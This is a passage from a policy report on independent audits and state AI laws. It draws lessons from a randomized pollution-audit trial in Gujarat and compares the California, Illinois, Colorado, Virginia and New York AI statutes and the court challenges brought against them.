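Some researchers doubt that money is the whole problem. Work that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, better incentives might change little.

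### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested several of these remedies together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The system already had strict rules. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were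 presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

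To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of the other plants. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a type of air pollution. The colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

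Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system do not explain the change. This is also evidence that auditors can be impartial under the right incentives.

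Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They thought the readings were genuine because these plants had long records of violations.

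The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

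The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The new rules had no clear effect on plants that skipped the audit. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, usually claiming not to be covered, much as many New York employers do.

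Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they made strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The board began changing its regulations to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial.

### From factories to AI models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest they studied also exists in AI and may be worse there. An auditor who lost one plant in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others, while a firm that specializes in auditing frontier models has only a few possible clients. The trial also shows the risk of relying on certification and rotation, since Gujarat had both when its auditors were inventing readings.

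The re-checks are harder to copy. Wastewater has a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team can repeat the measurement with the same equipment. Deciding whether a developer has followed its safety framework takes judgment, and two honest auditors may disagree. A second team could still check the facts behind those judgments, such as whether the developer ran a promised test before release, what the score was and who approved the launch. If an audit contained 50 such findings and the team re-checked ten at random, an auditor who had falsified three of the 50 would have about a 50 percent chance of being caught.

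Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial, and each visit lasted about a day. An auditor would need much longer to learn how a frontier developer trains and tests its models, and might have to start again with each new client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated businesses for more than a year at a time.

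Of the Gujarat results, the effect on behavior may be the least likely to carry over to AI developers. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the state pollution board could shut them down. No state frontier law gives officials that power over a developer, and the fines are small. More honest audits might therefore inform the public without making developers much more careful.

### Three laws compared

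Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, two months after Illinois enacted SB 315. None of the three laws provides for auditors to be randomly assigned, centrally paid or routinely re-checked.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who appoints the auditor? | The company, which may choose one that the state has designated | The company, from auditors on a state registry | The developer, with no state approval |
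| Who pays? | The company, at market rates | The company | The developer |
| What access does the law guarantee? | None | None, but the auditor must list important gaps | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, subject to the developer's security rules |
| Who sees the report? | Not specified | The company | The developer sees all of it; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit | Nothing for the company | No penalty for the result itself, but the attorney general can sue over violations |

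### California's voluntary verifiers

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO cannot be controlled by the company it assesses, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, false statements in its audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

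An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its own methods, governance and funding. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require it to tell the state what it found at any company, so the state could know nothing about the models the IVO has examined.

The legislature dropped much more ambitious proposals from earlier versions of the bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organizations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later version, analyzed by California State Assembly staff, would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance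 and a higher one for safety.

The legal presumption would have given developers strong reasons to get certified and to look for the easiest certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer might still pay for an audit to help its defense, but cannot count on a certificate for protection.

### A registry of auditors

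AB 1405 regulates the auditors more directly. From January 1, 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. Applicants must describe their services, certifications and procedures, but they don't have to pass an exam.

The independence rules are more substantial. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor cannot evaluate a system that it helped to design or run. It also cannot assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the subject of that audit in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client until they finish their part of the audit. Earlier versions would have made them wait until 12 months after the audit to take such a job, which would have done more to keep them from going easy on a future employer.

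The rules expressly allow auditors to accept reasonable payment from the client, so the main conflict of interest remains. Accountants can satisfy most of the law by following their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the Government Operations Agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. The law also protects the auditor's employees who report violations. But it does not require the agency to check a sample of audits, so enforcement will probably depend on complaints, as it mostly has in New York City. The auditor's client receives the report and has no reason to complain if it is too favorable, and people outside the company may never see it.

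### Illinois's yearly audit

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large frontier developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois requires an auditor, which must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on its findings.

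SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that earned most of its income from consulting for the developer would have one. California's AB 1405 would at least prevent that auditor from reviewing its own work. SB 315 also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The auditor's right to see documents is the strongest part of the law. It includes the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for material that thieves and foreign governments would want, but they could make it hard for an auditor to prove later what it saw. The act also doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" if the developer and auditor disagree. An auditor refused something important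 could say so in its report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any significant departures and assess the company's internal controls. The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, model reports and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would examine it only as far as the developer's framework deals with incidents. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, and a developer that commits to very little in its framework can pass the audit without doing much.

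Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, and the developer can keep its redactions even if they request access, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. The auditor will therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law. The attorney general might still get the full report through an investigation or lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

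A critical report does not itself lead to a fine, but it could help the attorney general prove that a developer broke its own framework. Such evidence is useful to an enforcer with few technical staff. The risk of a critical report also gives the developer a reason to prefer an auditor who finds only minor problems, and the act lets the developer hire one.

### Building a market first

California has written rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but no state has vetted those auditors. Supporters of California's approach think a market of competent auditors should exist before audits are required. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits. She also said that safety audits work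 best with a defined set of expectations, which the working groups under SB 813 could help produce. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments.

Qualified auditors are in short supply. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditing firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. If only two or three firms qualify in 2028, Illinois developers will have to accept whatever quality those firms offer, and the state will find it hard to disqualify one. New York City's bias audits show the risk of requiring audits before auditors agree on how to do them.

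The California Chamber of Commerce argued that even a registry can come too early. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors (Citizen Portal's account of the hearing). The final law only partly addresses her objection. It has detailed rules on independence, but auditors must follow recognized technical standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

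The cost of registration could also keep small firms out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final version may cost less to run, and the state could set lower fees and pay the rest itself.

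The main reply to the market-first argument is that a voluntary market may reward the wrong skills. Time and practice can produce competent auditors, but they don't make honesty profitable. Developers that expect good results will hire auditors, those that expect bad ones can decline, and auditors trying to win business will learn what clients like to read. Gujarat's audit market was 13 years old when the trial began, with certified auditors and compulsory demand, and its auditors had become good at selling cheap reports with readings just under the legal limit.

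Waiting also has a downside if developers build much more capable models in the meantime. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that starts on January 1. But the criteria for IVOs are not due until a year later, the same day Illinois's audit duty begins, and California's registry may not open until 2029. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably get little help from either California law.

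Illinois could then require developers to choose an auditor that California has designated, which would put some pressure on auditors because they could lose the designation. With new legislation, Illinois could also borrow more from Gujarat. It could raise the administration fee on large developers to pay for auditors whom officials assign for several years at a time, and for a second team to re-check some of their findings under the same security rules. That team would need the first auditor's evidence. SB 315 does not require anyone to keep it, but AB 1405 makes registered auditors keep theirs for ten years.

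## Vetoes, delays and repeal before enforcement

Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but it does not apply until 2028, so the legislature still has time to amend or repeal it. Colorado's legislature replaced its broad AI law, SB 24-205, before the strictest duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the original in May 2024 and the replacement two years later, 47 days before the original was due to start. Governors in California and Virginia vetoed strict bills, and New York's governor signed one only after legislative leaders agreed to cut it back.

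### Signed with reservations

SB 24-205 passed the Colorado House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead without Connecticut, even though the Polis administration wanted him to turn his bill into a task force.

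Polis signed the bill on May 17 but sent legislators a letter criticizing it. He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and worried that differing state rules would discourage innovation and competition. He hoped that industry leaders and others would "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails.

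Business groups had wanted Polis to veto the bill. In a letter of May 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the bill had been introduced without a full analysis of the gaps in existing law. A week after the signing, a group of trade associations wrote to Polis that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024)). The legislature had allowed more than 20 months for companies to prepare and for the attorney general to write rules. This delay also gave opponents time to get the law changed, which the governor encouraged them to do.

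### A failed revision and a delay

In late April 2025 Rodriguez himself introduced SB 25-318, which would have narrowed some of the law's definitions and exempted more small companies. Industry and consumer advocates could not agree on the bill, and about a week later he asked a committee to reject it. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, joined other Colorado politicians in asking for a delay until January 2027. The legislature adjourned without granting one.

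In August 2025 Polis called legislators back for a special session, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. They also tried again to rewrite the AI law, but talks broke down over how much liability software developers should share with the businesses that use their products. The legislature instead delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

A working group convened by Polis then took over the drafting. On March 17, 2026, it proposed a replacement that the governor strongly supported, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework* (2026). The group labeled its published draft "Version: KILO", which stands for K, the eleventh letter, so there were presumably ten earlier versions.

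After two years of argument, the Colorado legislature passed SB 26-189 in less than two weeks. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill was introduced on May 1, the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate committee hearing, none of whom opposed the bill outright. Twelve supported it, ten wanted amendments, and the working group's facilitator was neutral.

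The supporters included both the Colorado Technology Association and the state's American Civil Liberties Union. The witnesses who wanted amendments were just as mixed, and included the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a credit-data trade group, Consumer Reports, labor organizations and Data & Society. Civil rights groups may have accepted a weaker law because the stronger one had stalled. Weiser had already agreed to pause enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state. In *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time.

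### The two Colorado laws compared

The legislature removed nearly every duty that would have made companies check their own software for discrimination, but kept most of the duties toward people affected by a decision.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management program | Deployers | Removed |
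| Impact assessment | Deployers, yearly and within 90 days of a major change | Removed |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Deployers | Removed |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Had to help them assess discrimination risk | Kept, but covers uses, training data, known limits and instructions |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Deployers | Kept, and a prominent posting or link is enough |
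| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the tool's role | Description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days, with more on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |

Suppose a large landlord's screening software rejects 30 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of equally qualified Black applicants. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have had to check for such a gap every year and report any discrimination it found. Under the 2026 law, the landlord must explain each rejection but doesn't have to compare the groups. A rejected applicant sees only their own result, which isn't enough to detect a gap between groups.

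The surviving right to human review applies only where a review is "commercially reasonable", but it sets demanding standards for any review a deployer offers. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The deployer makes the first judgment about whether offering a review is reasonable, and a bank with 50,000 rejections a year will probably judge this differently from one with 50.

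SB 26-189 also requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer in discrimination suits under existing state law. It generally voids contract clauses that make one of them cover liability for the other's discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new liability rules a significant change. Vendors with strong bargaining power can no longer shift all the legal risk to the employers and landlords who license their software, so they have a reason to test the software even though no statute requires it.

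The removed duties might have achieved less than their supporters hoped. According to Plural's *SB24 205* (2024), a deployer that completed the required program, assessments and reviews would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. A company could have gained that protection with superficial paperwork, much as factories in Gujarat bought clean audits. Or the yearly assessments might have exposed problems that companies then fixed. There is no evidence either way, because no company had to complete an assessment. The repeal shows only that the duties lacked political support in Colorado in 2026.

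### Rules for the replacement

SB 26-189 left several important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11, planned to release a revised draft by September 23 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. The revised draft is dated October 6, nearly two weeks late.

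The law applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, and the rule defining that phrase is the most disputed. The August draft presented two tests for the public to choose between, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). Under the October draft, the law presumes that the software influenced the decision if its output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision matched it. The deployer can rebut this with evidence, such as a record showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

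Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. He is right about the logic, since a recruiter who ignores an accurate tool will still often agree with it. But the employer, not the applicant, has the records that could show why its recruiter rejected someone. In New York City, an employer can exempt itself from Local Law 144 by describing the software's score as one factor among several, and no outsider can check. Colorado's draft would make the employer produce the evidence. If the presumption is wrong in some case, the employer has the modest burden of sending notices and perhaps offering a review.

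The October draft would also give rejected applicants more information than the statute clearly requires. A deployer would have to name the sources of its data, including specific data brokers, and disclose the software's score on request. Crenshaw argues that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" requires only the kinds of sources. But the phrase could as easily require the specific sources, since it lists sources separately from categories. His objection to the rule on data held by third parties is stronger. The deployer would have 15 days to list every third party that has the information, and a company whose vendor buys from several brokers may not know them all.

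Weiser's office answered requests for more time in the draft's cover letter. As Crenshaw quotes it, the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies learn to comply. The Chamber complained that the letter didn't define those words. It wanted at least 12 months between final publication and the date the rules applied. Failing that, it asked Weiser to write the promise into the rules and state that isolated errors do not count as "knowing" or "repeated" violations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from other business groups about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws.

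The promise resembles New York City's "education-first approach". Colorado companies already have 60 days to fix most violations, and the legislature funded only 0.4 of a post to find them. A company that breaks the law carelessly in 2027 therefore has little to fear. But the Chamber is right that the promise is not binding. Weiser has served the two terms that Colorado allows and leaves office in January 2027, within weeks of the law taking effect, and his successor may have other priorities.

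Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly filed comments that called the rules a positive step but identified provisions deployers could use to evade their duties. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

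Weiser does not appear to have published final rules by early December, so companies may get only a few weeks' notice of what the law requires. Colorado will at least have better records of enforcement than New York City. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature each year how many cases the office filed, how many chances to fix a violation it offered and how many companies failed to use them.

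### The case for and against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before and during training. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary written shortly before the veto, a developer would have had to use reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to write a safety protocol, assess each model before using or releasing it, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. The attorney general could have sought damages and court orders, as well as civil penalties in limited circumstances, including actual harm to people or property.

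Legislators had already softened the bill. Earlier drafts would have created a state division to oversee developers, imposed criminal penalties for perjury, and required "reasonable assurance" of safety, a higher standard than reasonable care. The final bill also gave the attorney general less power to act before harm occurred.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Industry opponents argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. OpenAI added that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted that nobody would build products on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements.

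Anthropic gave the bill measured support after legislators adopted some of its amendments. The company expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that the market or Congress would act in time. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it let companies design their own protocols.

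Li's objection became weaker when legislators limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which excluded downloaded copies. A startup that rented access to a model could still lose it, though developers can already withdraw models for commercial reasons. Lofgren's point was stronger, especially against the audit. Two years later, auditors still had few agreed standards for judging a frontier developer. But the lack of standards also made developers' own assurances hard to trust, and the bill's supporters could reasonably answer that a legal duty would speed up the science.

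### Newsom's reasons and the second bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and that safety rules should be enforceable, but he objected mainly to the bill's coverage. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

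These reasons do not explain the law he signed a year later. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of where customers use them. It dropped duties he had not singled out in his veto message: reasonable care, the yearly audit, the shutdown capability and the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. It also dropped the state's express power to seek a court order. It kept, in some form, the published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster.

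In between, Newsom had asked a group of experts led by Li and two others for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. A draft of SB 53 from that summer would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final votes. Audit requirements have therefore failed twice in California, the second time despite years of notice and the experts' support for some kind of outside evaluation.

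### Virginia and New York

Virginia's HB 2094 resembled Colorado's first law. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care against discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. But it was narrower, because it covered software only when the output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. He argued that it would drive away jobs and investment and burden small firms without legal departments, and that other laws already prohibited discrimination.

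Youngkin and Polis, a Democrat, had much the same worry about the same kind of law, but Polis signed his state's bill. Youngkin's veto left Virginia with no statute, so businesses there had no reason to negotiate. In Colorado, the strict law would start automatically if the two sides failed to agree, so industry groups had to offer something to get rid of it. This may be why Coloradans have a right to an explanation, a correction and sometimes a human review, while Virginians got none of these from HB 2094.

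New York's governor can also agree with legislative leaders to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in its next session. Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025, after proposing to replace most of it with the text of California's SB 53. The final amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

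The legislature kept some of what it wanted, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also gained the office in the Department of Financial Services, which has no equivalent in SB 53. The state ended up with weaker duties but a regulator better placed to enforce them, which may have been a good trade for a law that depends on somebody reading the documents.

### Which duties survive

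The same kinds of duty disappeared in different states, with some exceptions:

| Kind of duty | Colorado | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet a general standard of care or safety | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Write a plan for managing risk | Dropped | Kept, and the developer must publish it | Kept, and the developer must publish it |
| Report problems to the state | Dropped | Kept, with a narrower definition | Kept, with a narrower definition |
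| Inform the public or the people affected | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced |

Duties to disclose information survived better than duties to meet a standard. Colorado was an exception, since it dropped reports to the attorney general, a form of disclosure, but kept human review. Companies seem to have been more willing to accept duties whose content they control. A developer writes its own framework under SB 53, and a Colorado deployer decides whether a human review is commercially reasonable. By contrast, an impact assessment or outside audit can produce findings that a plaintiff or prosecutor can use against the company.

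Some similar duties have survived elsewhere, so neither risk assessments nor compulsory audits are politically impossible. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that require risk assessments from businesses using software for significant decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that those rules exempt many smaller companies, whereas Colorado's law has no minimum company size. Illinois enacted a compulsory audit for frontier developers less than two years after Newsom's veto.

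### Why the strict duties disappeared

Lobbying explains some of this. Trade groups asked Colorado for changes from the start, and the 2026 law contains many of them. But they failed to stop the bill in 2024 or get it revised in spring 2025, so industry pressure was not enough by itself. They succeeded once the governor, the attorney general and the bill's own sponsor all wanted a change.

The cost of compliance was a legitimate concern, although its size is unknown. HR Dive (2024) reported that deployers would have to assess their systems every year and again within 90 days of a modification. If vendors substantially changed each tool twice a year, an employer with ten covered tools could have owed up to 30 assessments annually. A large bank could handle that with a small compliance team, but a company with 60 employees might stop using the tools. The cost might have justified exempting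 more small companies or requiring fewer assessments, and legislators could have done either without removing the duty for everyone.

Vague drafting is a weaker explanation. Critics complained about terms such as "reasonable care", but the replacement law uses "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable", which are no clearer. The attorney general is still trying to define "materially influence". The legislature also removed impact assessments, which were among the more specific requirements in the old law.

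Fear of losing business is the explanation that best fits the timing. Polis raised it when he signed the first law, Lamont's veto threat left Colorado to act alone, and Youngkin made it his main argument. A company's announcement that it is leaving is easier for a governor to see than the applicants whom an unexamined algorithm rejected. But companies can easily threaten to leave, and none of these laws was in force long enough to show whether they would have left. California's experience with SB 53 suggests that governors may worry less about a law once most leading developers say they can accept it.

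The process in Colorado began before the federal pressure. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, after Polis's letter, the failed revision and the first delay. The order and xAI's lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to finish quickly. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original 2024 law that summer.

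The length of the wait before a law takes effect may matter as much as any of these pressures. Colorado scheduled its law to start more than 20 months after it was signed, then added another five months. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, so developers had to publish their frameworks before anyone could organize a campaign for delay. But SB 53 was also milder, which gave companies less reason to fight it, so the comparison proves little. A legislature can still shorten the wait by starting the simple duties at once and delaying only those that need rules or trained auditors. Illinois partly did this by requiring incident reports from January 2027 and audits a year later, which leaves developers and their lobbyists more time to prepare for the audits or lobby against them.

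## Court challenges and federal preemption

The long delay before the start date of Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, gave companies time to sue as well as lobby. On April 9, 2026, 82 days before the law was due to take effect, xAI asked a federal court in Colorado to block it. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later, and on April 27 the court suspended enforcement. The suspension also covers the replacement law, SB 26-189, so Colorado may be unable to penalize anyone under it for months after it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

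### xAI's complaint

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has no offices in Colorado. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the 2024 law would cover it anyway, because customers can use Grok to screen résumés or process mortgage applications. The company did not have to break the law first, since a well-founded fear of enforcement is enough to sue. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims.

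The main claims concern free speech. xAI argues that choosing a model's training data and tuning its answers is expression, like designing a video game. It says a duty to prevent discriminatory results would force it to retrain or restrict Grok, letting the state change xAI's message. It also objects to having to publish and report how it deals with discrimination.

This argument is strongest for a general-purpose model, because a change that makes Grok fairer at ranking job applicants might also alter its answers on other subjects. It is weaker for software that only scores applicants. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the US Supreme Court said that a ban on hiring discrimination can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without counting as a regulation of speech. Colorado could argue the same about a score that leads a bank to reject people because of their race.

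xAI's equal protection claim concerns an exemption. The law prohibited "unlawful differential treatment or impact", but not the use of software to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The federal government's own complaint alleges that the law both compels and authorizes discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. In its announcement, the Justice Department described the exemption as a carveout for discriminatory algorithms. As xAI quotes it, the exemption was narrower. It covered steps such as advertising a job to more women, but not favoring women among those who applied.

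The claim that the law compels discrimination assumes that a company required to avoid unequal results will adjust its decisions by race or sex. A court that accepted this might also question other laws that restrict practices based on their effects, including New York State's Human Rights Law. Local Law 144 is less vulnerable to this claim because employers must publish the gaps between groups but don't have to close them.

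The commerce claim relies on a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate trade far more than they benefit their own residents. xAI objected that the law could apply to a system built and used entirely outside Colorado if it affected a single Colorado resident. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. That ruling makes it hard for xAI to object to rules for a product it sells in Colorado. The frontier laws also depend on a state's power to regulate products made elsewhere but sold within its borders, since developers may train their models anywhere.

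A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. xAI complained that Colorado had not adequately defined terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and had left their meaning to the attorney general, who was also the only enforcer. Regulators can meet this objection by writing clear rules, so Attorney General Weiser's disputed definition of "materially influence" may help the new law survive in court. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because it does not define "materially increased catastrophic risk".

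xAI's complaint quotes criticism of the law from the officials who would have to defend it. It cites the letter Governor Polis wrote when he signed the bill, in which he criticized it, and quotes Weiser, the defendant, who called the law "really problematic" in August 2025.

The grounds threaten different duties:

| Ground | Duties most at risk | Duties at less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Changing a model's answers; publishing opinions on disputed subjects | Getting consent before collecting data |
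| Interstate commerce | Duties on companies with little connection to the state | Duties on local employers and landlords |
| Vagueness | General standards such as reasonable care | Deadlines and numerical thresholds |
| Equal protection | Avoiding unequal results between groups | Giving every applicant the same notice |
| Preemption | Any duty that conflicts with a federal statute | Duties on subjects that Congress has left to the states |

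SB 26-189 avoids much of the original legal challenge because it drops the duties aimed at preventing discrimination. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, and the remaining requirements it could challenge mostly concern notices, explanations and documentation.

### Disclosure laws on trial

xAI has also challenged a California law that consists entirely of disclosure duties. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The company sued around the time the law took effect in January 2026. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

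How strictly a judge reviews such a law often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

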